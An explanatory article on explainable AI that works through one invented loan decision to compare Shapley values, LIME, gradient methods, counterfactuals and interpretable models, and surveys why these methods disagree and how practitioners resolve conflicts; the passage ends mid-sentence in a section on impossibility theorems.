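# Explaining one AI decision with several methods: manipulation of explanations and what agreement between them shows

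## Three ways to explain one decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that studies why models produce the outputs they do. Some of this research looks at models as a whole, but much of it tries to explain one output for one input, as when a loan applicant asks why a bank's model refused them. Many models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the program, so researchers have built methods that produce an explanation afterwards, often by running the model again on altered inputs. Others argue for using models simple enough to read in the first place.

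Three kinds of explanation matter most for a single decision. A feature attribution gives each input feature (an item of information the model receives, such as income) a signed score for its part in the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. An inherently interpretable model is one whose computation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a table of points. The taxonomy in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also includes methods that find the training examples with the most influence on a prediction.

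### The loan model

A lender scores every application with one formula:

score = income + 4 × years employed − 2 × debt

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the lender approves any application that scores 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, 2 years of employment and a debt of 10. The score is 40 + 8 − 20 = 28, so the lender refuses the application. The average applicant has an income of 50, 5 years of employment and a debt of 6, and scores 50 + 20 − 12 = 58, which is enough for approval.

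The example is invented and much simpler than a real credit model, which may use dozens or hundreds of features. But anyone can check every explanation of it by hand.

### Scoring the features

This applicant scored 28, 30 points below the average applicant's score of 58. An attribution divides that gap among income, employment and debt. The average applicant is the baseline here, meaning the reference input (or set of inputs) against which an attribution measures each feature.

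Shapley's rule, from game theory, is a way to make such divisions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. One way to find an employee's share is to have the staff arrive one at a time, record how much the profit rises when that employee comes in, and average the rise over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, unified several attribution methods under this rule and named the result SHAP. In SHAP, the features are the employees and the prediction is the profit. A feature "arrives" when its value switches from the baseline's to the applicant's.

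For the loan, start with the average applicant at 58. Switching income from 50 to 40 lowers the score to 48. Switching employment from 5 years to 2 lowers it to 36, and switching debt from 6 to 10 brings it down to 28. The other five orders of arrival produce exactly the same drops, because the model is linear: it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the effect of one feature never depends on the others. Averaging therefore changes nothing, and the rule shrinks to

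Shapley value = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

That gives 1 × (40 − 50) = −10 for income, 4 × (2 − 5) = −12 for years employed and −2 × (10 − 6) = −8 for debt. The three values sum to −30, which is the whole gap.

When features interact, the order in which they are added matters. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a model that multiplies two features, both 1 in the case being explained and both 0 in the baseline. The first feature added contributes nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second contributes the full 1. Averaged over the two orders, each gets a half. This averaging, Shapley's division, is appealing because Lundberg and Lee showed that it is the only method that explains a prediction as a sum of feature scores and also meets three conditions: the scores account for the whole prediction, a missing feature gets zero,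 and a feature's score never falls when the model changes in a way that increases its contribution.

Three features make 8 combinations of switched and unswitched values, but 20 features make more than a million, so SHAP software usually works from a sample of combinations or exploits the structure of a particular type of model. The combinations also mix the applicant's values with baseline values, and some don't resemble any real person. If the lender's model also used age, one combination might describe a 19-year-old with 15 years of employment. An artificial input unlike anything in the real data is called off-distribution, and the model's output for it may mean very little. The short formula for linear models also assumes that the features are independent. Income and years of employment seldom are, and versions of SHAP handle this dependence differently.

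LIME instead imitates the model near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to need only a model's outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and gives less weight to copies further from the original. It then fits a simple linear model to the weighted results, usually with a limit on the number of features, and the fitted coefficients are the explanation. One copy of the refused applicant might have an income of 43 and a debt of 9, which scores 33. Another might have an income of 38 and 3 years of employment, which scores 30. A plain linear fit to enough of these copies recovers the weights 1, 4 and −2, because the score is linear. These weights are slopes, in points per unit of change, and involve no average applicant. The standard software for tabular data has settings that affect its figures. Garreau and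 von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that with enough samples its explanation of a linear model is still proportional to the model's coefficients and leaves out features the model does not use. But changing one of the settings can make an important feature disappear from the explanation, according to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020).

Gradient methods use the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes, which neural network software computes routinely. For the loan score, the gradient is just the weights again, 1, 4 and −2. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as a network's counterpart to a linear model's coefficients, and they call the gradient multiplied by the feature values a reasonable starting point for attribution. Here that product is 40, 8 and −20, which sums to the score of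 28. As Chen and colleagues point out, multiplying coefficients by values implicitly uses a baseline of zero, here a person with no income, no employment and no debt. Gradients also fail wherever the output is flat. The lender's final yes or no is an extreme case. One more euro of income leaves the application refused, so the gradient of the decision is zero for every feature, even though the features determined it. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to address this problem. The method adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, and the resulting scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. On the loan score, with the average applicant as baseline, they are −10, −12 and −8, the same as the Shapley values.

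### Finding a change that reverses the decision

None of these scores is advice. An applicant who learns that employment cost 12 points still does not know what would have secured the loan, and that is the gap counterfactual explanations fill. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them with a refused loan as the example: the applicant earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with £45,000. In their definition, some variables take new values, everything else stays constant, and the model returns a different result. Ideally the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives the usual mathematical form, a search for the changed input x′ that minimises

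λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures the size of the change from the original input x. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts against a large change.

The refused applicant is 22 points short of 50. Raising income by 22, to 62, would be enough on its own. So would 5.5 more years of employment, since each year is worth 4 points. Repaying debt would not be enough on its own, because it would take a repayment of 11 and the applicant owes only 10. Clearing the whole debt would bring the score to 48, and the applicant would still be refused.

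| Feature | Weight | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Shapley value | Change that reaches 50 by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 1 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 22 more |
| Years employed | 4 | 2 | 5 | −12 | 5.5 more |
| Debt (thousand euros) | −2 | 10 | 6 | −8 | none (48 at zero debt) |

Shapley values and counterfactuals measure different distances, so debt can account for 8 of the missing points even though no change in debt would get the application approved. The Shapley values divide up the 30-point gap between this applicant and the average one, while a counterfactual has to close the 22-point gap between this applicant and the threshold.

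Changes can also be combined. Clearing the debt and earning 2 more gives exactly 50. Wachter and colleagues expected several counterfactuals to be available in most cases, and thought a varied set would often help more than the nearest one alone, because it matters which things a person can change. Someone who needs the money this spring, for example, can't wait to complete another five and a half years of employment.

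Counterfactuals are unusually easy to check. Anyone who can run the model can enter an income of 62, 2 years and a debt of 10, and see whether the lender would approve. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a tool inherently faithful if running the model directly shows whether its claims are true. An explanation inferred from intermediate quantities may be useful, but running the model does not show in the same way whether it is true.

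### Reading the model itself

The lender's formula is already an explanation, and a better one than any of those above. Lundberg and Lee, whose method is meant for models too complex to read, write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Anyone who has the formula, the threshold and the average applicant can work out the Shapley values and the counterfactuals by hand, but someone who has only −10, −12 and −8 cannot recover the weights or discover that the threshold is 50.

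How far this applies depends on the model's size. A linear model with hundreds of features has the same form as the loan formula, but Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect any user to understand its predictions, even with every weight visible. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that keeping models small often doesn't reduce accuracy. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. A list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted rearrest equally well. A Rashomon set is the set of different models that perform about equally well on the same task, and Rudin hopes that such a set will often contain a readable model.

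Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more guarded. They consider "inherently interpretable" a claim that somebody has to verify. Their example is attention, the mechanism in language models that gives some words more weight than others. Several researchers had treated it as a readable record of the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on that.

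The claim also depends on which model makes the decision. Suppose the lender really decides with a neural network and publishes the three-term formula as a description of it. Not a symbol on the page has changed, but the formula is now a surrogate model, a simple model that somebody has fitted to imitate a complex one. The 28 is no longer the reason for the refusal. It is an estimate of what the network does. (LIME fits a surrogate too, though only for the neighbourhood of one input.)

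The usual check on a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it reaches the same decision as the original. Rudin objected that a surrogate with 90% fidelity gives a wrong account one time in ten, and that even one with near-perfect fidelity can use different features from the original. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Because both features correlate with race in the data she worked with, a surrogate built on race could still imitate the model fairly well. She believed that the news organisation ProPublica had mistaken a surrogate's features for the original's when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

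### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes how a model behaves or how it computes. A surrogate built on race lacks faithfulness in the second sense, because it describes the model's behaviour tolerably well but doesn't describe its computation at all.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. If the lender's letter gave a recent change of address as the reason for the refusal, most applicants would believe it, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the formula contains no address. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation was possibly the worst kind for a judge to rely on. They also held that people cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation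 simpler than its model always leaves something out, so they wanted researchers to ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the features that an explanation picks out and records whether the prediction holds up. Another deletes those features and records how far the prediction falls. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that either measure is mistaken. They argue that the general requirement of faithfulness leaves open what the explanation claims, which comparisons test that claim and how to combine the results, and that whoever runs the evaluation has to justify those choices for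 the setting.

The explanations of the loan decision are easy to check because their claims are precise. The Shapley value of −12 for employment implies that raising employment from 2 years to the average of 5, with income and debt unchanged, should add 12 points, and the score does rise from 28 to 40.

### Who wants the explanation

Developers use explanations to find faults in their own models. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. A developer looking for faults has no motive to prefer a flattering explanation to a correct one.

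The refused applicant has different aims, which Wachter and colleagues list as understanding the decision, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what would bring a better result next time. The applicant usually cannot see the model and may not know how an explanation of it is produced. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, doubt that many end users know how SHAP arrives at a high or low score, although SHAP and LIME are the most popular tools of their kind.

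The provider, the party that issues the explanation, is normally the lender. US law obliges lenders to state their principal reasons for a refusal, but this does not align their interests with the applicant's. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this an adversarial setting, in contrast to the cooperative setting of a developer at work. The lender can foresee that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has reason to issue one that is hard to challenge. For example, a lender that would rather not discuss how heavily it weighs employment could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of 62 would have been enough. Providers also have more ordinary motives for saying little, such as trade secrets and the fear that applicants will game the score. An auditor, the outside party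 that checks the explanation, may act for the applicant or investigate the lender's decisions more widely, but its access to the model limits how thorough it can be.

Anyone who produces or checks such explanations therefore faces three questions. The first is which methods to combine. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 22 of whom said that they almost always used several methods on the same prediction. The loan shows why, because the Shapley values, the counterfactuals and the formula each answer a question that a person might reasonably ask. The second is whether anyone has manipulated the result by deliberately shaping the model, its data or the choice of explanation so that the explanation misleads. Researchers call this fairwashing when the aim is to make an unfair model look fair.

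Two explanations of a decision agree to the extent that they share top features, rankings or signs, and 21 of the 25 data scientists had met cases where explanations disagreed. Agreement is more reassuring than disagreement but no easier to interpret. SHAP and integrated gradients gave identical numbers for the refused applicant, but both used the same average applicant as a baseline and both explained a linear score, so it is unclear how much the second set of numbers adds to the first.

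## Why correct methods give different answers

SHAP and integrated gradients agree about the refused applicant, but other correct methods disagree with them and with each other. The gradient of the loan score is 1 for income, 4 for years employed and −2 for debt. Gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the applicant's value for that feature, gives 40, 8 and −20. Ignoring signs, the gradient ranks employment first, debt second and income last, while gradient × input ranks them in the reverse order. The Spearman's rank correlation between the two is therefore −1, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The Shapley values, −10 for income, −12 for employment and −8 for debt, rank employment first, income second and debt last. That ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with the gradient's and −0.5 with gradient × input's.

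The three methods give different numbers because they measure different things. All three sets of numbers are exact, and the model is linear, so neither error nor complexity explains the difference. The gradient is the number of points that one more unit of a feature would add. Gradient × input is the number of points that the feature contributes to the applicant's total of 28. The Shapley value is the number of points by which the feature moves the applicant's score away from the average of 58. Employment can therefore have a gradient of +4 and a Shapley value of −12, because another year would raise the score and this applicant has fewer years than average.

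With a linear model, anyone who knows which question each method answers can convert one answer into another. Dividing 40, 8 and −20 by the applicant's values (40, 2 and 10) gives the model's weights, 1, 4 and −2. So does dividing the Shapley values by the applicant's distances from the average (−10, −3 and 4). A ranking without scores can't be converted this way, and it can also depend on the unit of measurement. If the lender recorded employment in months, its weight would be a third of a point per month, and the gradient would rank employment last instead of first. The other two methods would give the same scores, because the applicant's value would grow twelvefold as the weight shrank.

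With less simple models the answers no longer convert so neatly, and four choices account for most of the differences: the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature, the path from the baseline to the input, and the neighbourhood in which a method examines the model. (Counterfactual explanations differ for another reason, which is that many changes can reverse one decision.)

### The baseline

Suppose another applicant earns the average income of 50. Income contributes 50 points when measured from zero, and will probably be the largest item in the explanation, but it contributes nothing when measured from the average applicant.

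Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that methods disagree mainly because their scores measure different things. Gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, as does SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input measures contributions relative to a fixed reference of zero, which the user may not know about. Integrated gradients lets the user choose the reference. Shapley-based methods for neural networks average over many reference inputs, so their scores describe the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

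Koenen and Wright trained neural networks on simulated data in which they knew each feature's true effect. They then checked whether a feature's scores rose and fell with its true effect across 1,000 test cases. Integrated gradients with an average baseline and the Shapley-based methods tracked the true effects closely. Gradient × input did well when effects were linear and worse when they were not. For continuous features, the correlations between plain gradients and the true effects were scattered around zero. However, when only half of 20 features affected the outcome and the effects were linear, plain gradients separated the relevant features from the rest almost perfectly.

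A developer can set the baseline without meaning to when preparing the data. Many developers standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero then stands for the average applicant. On a standardised version of the loan model, gradient × input gives −10, −12 and −8, the same as SHAP, although it gave 40, 8 and −20 on the raw figures. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, most methods other than plain gradients also largely agreed once the features were centred on zero.

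Their conclusion that baselines are mainly responsible is probably too broad. They measured agreement with ordinary correlation, which ignores any constant shift in the scores, and a new baseline produces just such a shift when effects add up. Their simulated data also had no correlated features or interactions, as they acknowledge. Without correlation, it doesn't matter how a method treats absent features, and without interactions, the path doesn't matter. The simulations show that baselines can produce much disagreement on their own, but they can't show how baselines compare with causes the design excluded.

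### What it means for a feature to be absent

Shapley's rule needs the model's output for combinations in which some features are absent, but most models can't run with missing inputs, so the method has to fill in values for the absent features. One option is to take those values from the baseline, whatever the other features are. Another is to condition on the features that are present, which means using values that usually accompany them.

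Independent replacement and conditioning, two ways of filling in absent features, can give different outputs even for a very simple model. Suppose a model has two inputs and returns the first, so f = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁. Both inputs average 0, and the case to explain is (1, 1). Under either method, the output is 0 when both features are absent and 1 when both are present or only x₁ is. The methods differ when only x₂ is present. Independent replacement sets x₁ to its average, 0, so the output is 0. Conditioning sets x₁ to 1, because x₁ always equals x₂ in the data, so the output is 1.

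Shapley's rule then averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Under independent replacement, x₁ contributes 1 in either order and x₂ contributes nothing, so the scores are (1, 0). Under conditioning, whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5), and x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

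*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats it as a serious defect that conditioning gives a nonzero score to x₂, which the model does not use. Shapley's guarantee that a feature with no effect scores zero still holds, but it applies to the table of outputs that conditioning constructs, and that table does depend on x₂. A person who wants an explanation cares about the model itself. The paper defends independent replacement on causal grounds. Setting one of the model's inputs to a chosen value is an intervention that leaves the other inputs unchanged.

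Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditioning for risk management, because independent replacement runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) here, and can give strongly correlated features implausibly large scores. Sarpong and Commey themselves recommend independent replacement as the default for models built from decision trees, and suggest also discussing the conditional version when the correlation is meaningful.

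The right choice for an auditor depends on the accusation they are investigating. Suppose the lender's system receives each applicant's age and ignores it. Older applicants have usually worked for longer, so conditioning would still assign age some importance. That would be a false alarm if the auditor is asking whether the formula uses age, but useful if the question is whether age helps to predict the lender's score. You often can't tell from a method's name which version somebody ran. For example, TreeSHAP, the standard SHAP software for tree models, offers both.

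The same problem arises outside Shapley methods, in the choice of a replacement value. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) varied only the settings of one attribution method. Their model marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. The method alters one patch at a time and records how much the predicted probability of water changes elsewhere in the image. They tried three patch sizes and five ways of altering a patch, including filling it with the darkest value in the image data, filling it with the average value of dry land, and shuffling its pixels.

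The explanations sometimes reversed when the patches were filled differently. In scenes dominated by wide rivers, filling patches with the dry-land average made water count in favour of the prediction and land count against it. Shuffling the pixels in the same scenes had the opposite effect. Filling patches with the darkest value gave both water and land mostly positive scores. Water looks dark on radar, so a patch of the darkest value on dry land resembles a small lake, and the model responds to that lake as well as to the loss of the land underneath. Changing the patch size also changed the scores, because a large patch can cover a narrow river and both its banks and give all three a single score.

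Some versions were better than others. Schlegel and Hänsch removed the regions that each explanation ranked highest and measured the model's performance. With the darkest-value explanations, performance barely changed at first and collapsed only after the removal reached the water. When an explanation ranked water first, performance usually fell at once. Some of the disagreement between explanations therefore comes from a poor choice of replacement that introduces its own signal, and not from differences between equally good questions.

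### The path

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but other routes are possible and can divide the total score differently between features. The earlier example model multiplies two features, both 0 in the baseline and both 1 in the input. Along the straight line, both features rise together and each receives a half. If the first feature rises all the way to 1 before the second starts to rise, the first receives 0, because the output stays at 0 while the second feature is 0, and the second receives 1. The scores sum to 1 on both routes because the endpoints fix the total.

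Shapley's rule averages over all the paths that switch one feature at a time, while integrated gradients follows a straight line. The two methods agree for this product and for any model that simply adds up separate effects. They differ for f = x₁ × x₂², where integrated gradients gives x₁ a third of the credit and x₂ two thirds, while Shapley's rule gives each half. Sarpong and Commey point out that the straight line is the natural choice if a method must treat interchangeable features alike. Some versions for images give up that property and use paths that avoid regions where the gradient is uninformative.

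### The neighbourhood

Methods also differ in how large a region around the input they consider. Sarpong and Commey use a model whose output climbs steeply and then levels off, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993. The slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034, so the gradient makes the feature look almost irrelevant, while integrated gradients attributes the whole 0.993 to it. A credit model would behave like this if extra income stopped affecting its output above a certain level. Integrated gradients would then show a high earner's income as decisive, while the gradient would show it as negligible.

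Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, built a general account of disagreement on this idea. They treat an explanation as a simple model g that imitates the original model f near an input x₀. A method makes random alterations ξ to the input and chooses the g that minimises the average of

ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)

where ℓ, the loss, measures the mismatch between f and g on an altered copy. Some methods match the outputs of the two models and others match their gradients. Han and colleagues proved that eight popular methods all fit this description with a linear g, and differ only in the loss and in the alterations that define the neighbourhood. Two of the eight are new here. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to a sample of feature combinations, and occlusion removes one feature at a time.

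| How the method alters the input | Methods | Scores for the loan (income, years, debt) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds random noise to the values | C-LIME, SmoothGrad, and the gradient as the noise shrinks to nothing | 1, 4, −2 |
| Scales the whole input towards zero | Integrated gradients, and gradient × input as the scaling shrinks to nothing | 40, 8, −20 |
| Sets some features to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | 40, 8, −20 |

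The baseline is zero throughout the table, so integrated gradients and KernelSHAP no longer give −10, −12 and −8. LIME appears in two forms. One uses copies of the application with an income of 43 or 38, and Han and colleagues call it C-LIME. They use the name LIME only for the other form, which switches features on and off.

They also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the largest mismatch, over all inputs, between the model and the linear model closest to it. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its largest error is at least d. Searching for the best explanation is therefore futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood. For the loan model, d is zero, so the theorem places no limit on accuracy. The rows of the table differ for this model only because the noise-based methods multiply their coefficients by the feature's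 value, while the others multiply theirs by a switch or a scaling factor.

The theorem makes it hard to settle disagreements between methods by testing them. Han and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy for 100 cases, altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest, and measured how little the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, the methods in the lower two rows of the table did best. When they added noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. In each test, the best methods were those that alter inputs in the same way as the test.

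Han and colleagues nevertheless argue that an explanation should recover the original model if that model is itself linear. For continuous data, they therefore prefer methods that return the weights 1, 4 and −2, or versions of the other methods modified to do the same. Koenen and Wright hold that an ideal method applied to a linear model should give scores proportional to weight times value (here 40, 8 and −20), and they consider gradients unsuitable for dividing up a prediction. These standards conflict even for a linear model, although neither paper contains a mathematical error. The first suits a developer who wants to know how the model would treat slightly different applicants, while the second suits someone accounting for the 28 points this applicant received.

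### Six measures of agreement

To find out how often methods disagree in practice, researchers first need a way to count. Krishna and colleagues took theirs from their interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, 19 paid attention to signs, 18 to the order of the top features, and 16 to the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable. The resulting measures ignore the raw scores. Four of them look at the k features with the largest scores in each explanation:

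- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that both explanations include.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two apply to any set of features that interests the user. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. These are the results for the loan, with k = 2 for the first four measures and all three features for the others:

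| Measure | Gradient and gradient × input | Gradient and SHAP | Gradient × input and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Of the three pairs, the gradient and gradient × input have the best signed rank agreement, because both rank debt second with a minus sign, but they also have the worst possible rank correlation. Saying that two explanations "largely agree" therefore means little without specifying the measure.

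A report of feature agreement should give k, the number of top features compared. With only three features to choose from, every pair of explanations would score a perfect 1 at k = 3. The same arithmetic affects real studies. Two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and random lists would score 0.71 on average.

### How much methods disagree in practice

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The four datasets were a table of 4,937 criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, a table of 1,000 German loan applicants, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs.

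On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, as Han and colleagues' account predicts. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on at least some defendants. Disagreement was stronger for the German loans, possibly because there were 20 features to rank instead of 7. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a nearly linear model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so methods go wrong in different ways. That may be part of the reason, but the loan score shows that rankings can be exact opposites without any complexity or approximation.

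Koenen and Wright repeated the COMPAS comparison and found the same low agreement on feature rankings. But when they compared each feature's scores across many defendants, most methods other than plain gradients correlated highly. Methods can therefore broadly agree about which defendants a feature counts against most, yet disagree about which feature matters most for one defendant. A person who receives an explanation sees only how the features compare in their own case.

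Agreement was lower on text. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This is a strict measure, since a word counts only if both methods put it in exactly the same position. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, later found that some of the disagreement on text comes from comparing words instead of phrases. If one method picks "are" and another picks "standing" from the phrase "are standing", they disagree on the word but agree on the phrase. Agreement rose when Kamp and colleagues compared phrases, but some increase was inevitable because their average text had 24 word units and only 15 phrases, which left less room for two selections to differ. They also found that methods had systematic preferences. Punctuation made up roughly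 a tenth of the top four choices for integrated gradients and gradient × input, although it was very unlikely to have helped the model.

On photographs, Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of about 0.90 and shared 95% of their top regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The researchers suggest that this difference may come from the size of the unit scored. That may well be right, but the two pairs also differ in how their methods work. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch regions off and fit a linear model, whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are in different rows of Han and colleagues' table and also disagreed on tabular data.

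*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found the same mixture of agreement and disagreement when it compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. It ranked features for the model as a whole instead of for single decisions. The methods shared 8 of their top 10 features, but LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns their home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The two orderings of the 8 shared features correlated only weakly (0.43 on Kendall's scale, which runs from −1 to 1). With so few features, that figure is statistically compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

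*XALIGN* (2026), whose cases include a German credit dataset, reports that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes give the same feature opposite signs. Conflicts between LIME and the other two are unsurprising, but TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, so a difference between them suggests that KernelSHAP used too few samples or that the two methods treated absent features differently.

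The same pattern appears inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features of a model classifying sentences as positive or negative. Rank correlations among integrated gradients, another gradient-based method and SHAP ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. None of the three correlated with the weights of a probe, a small classifier trained on the same features. A weight and a contribution are different quantities here for the same reason that 4 and −12 are in the loan example.

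### How practitioners chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues ran a separate study of what people do when explanations conflict. They recruited 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies, and showed each five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. Participants saw at least some disagreement in almost every pair, and in 68% of their answers they said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They then said which explanation they would rely on.

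Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicting pairs that included it, and gradient × input in 7%. Their most common reason, at 33%, was that one method was better in general, because of its theory or its more recent paper. Another 32% of reasons were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data. None of these reasons concerns what the methods measure. Choosing by intuition is especially risky because it favors plausible explanations and will tend to reject a correct explanation of a model that has learned something strange.

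Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The numbers are small and the study dates from 2022, but the participants used or studied these tools, and most refused applicants will know far less about them.

### Working through a disagreement

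Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for handling conflicting explanations. For a lender or an auditor with two such explanations, it has five steps, and most apparent conflicts should disappear before the last one.

1. Check that both explain the same output. One may explain the score of 28 and the other the yes-or-no decision, whose gradient is zero. One may explain approval and the other refusal, which reverses every sign. A data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about two explanations of a loan denial that gave bankruptcy opposite signs, and this would be the first thing to rule out.
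2. Check that both use the same features. Employment in months and employment in years will rank differently under the gradient. Software often splits a question such as home ownership into several yes-or-no features, and an explanation that adds their scores together will not match one that lists them separately.
3. Check that both use the same baseline and fill in absent features in the same way. For LIME, also check the size of the neighbourhood. An explanation that measures from zero and one that measures from the average applicant should be expected to differ, and each needs a label that states its question.
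4. Check that both used enough samples. Run each method again with a new random seed, and then with a much larger sample. If two runs of LIME differ as much as LIME differs from SHAP, the difference between the methods tells nobody anything. Krishna and colleagues took this precaution, and with only seven features in the COMPAS data they could compute KernelSHAP from all 128 combinations, so sampling error does not explain their results.
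5. Treat whatever remains as a real conflict and look for its cause. Two correct calculations of the same quantity cannot differ, so if every setting matches, the software contains an error or somebody has misreported a setting.

Methods that match on all these points can still follow different paths. Integrated gradients and Shapley values measured from the same single baseline give identical scores for any model that adds up separate effects, as the loan score does. If exact calculations give two features a third and two thirds by one method and a half each by the other, the model must do more than add up their separate effects. An auditor told that the lender uses a plain points formula then has good reason to doubt it. Sarpong and Commey therefore go too far when they say that disagreement under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model", because it can also reveal how the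 model combines features.

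## Combining the three kinds of explanation for one decision

A lender may have Shapley values, counterfactuals and a formula for the same refusal. The simplest option, and usually the best for a single decision, is to keep them separate and use each to answer a different question. The lender can also define one kind of explanation in terms of another, as researchers have done for attributions and counterfactuals. If it has several attributions, it can average them into a single list of scores.

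### Keeping the explanations separate

An applicant who receives only the Shapley values will probably infer from income's score of −10 that earning a little more would help. That is true for this lender, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the inference is unsafe in general.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate feature effects, each feature gets the same score it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

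Suppose a user has the scores for one case and two hypotheses about a feature, for example that the output rises when income goes up slightly and that it falls. The user can apply any rule to choose between them, provided the rule uses only the scores. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

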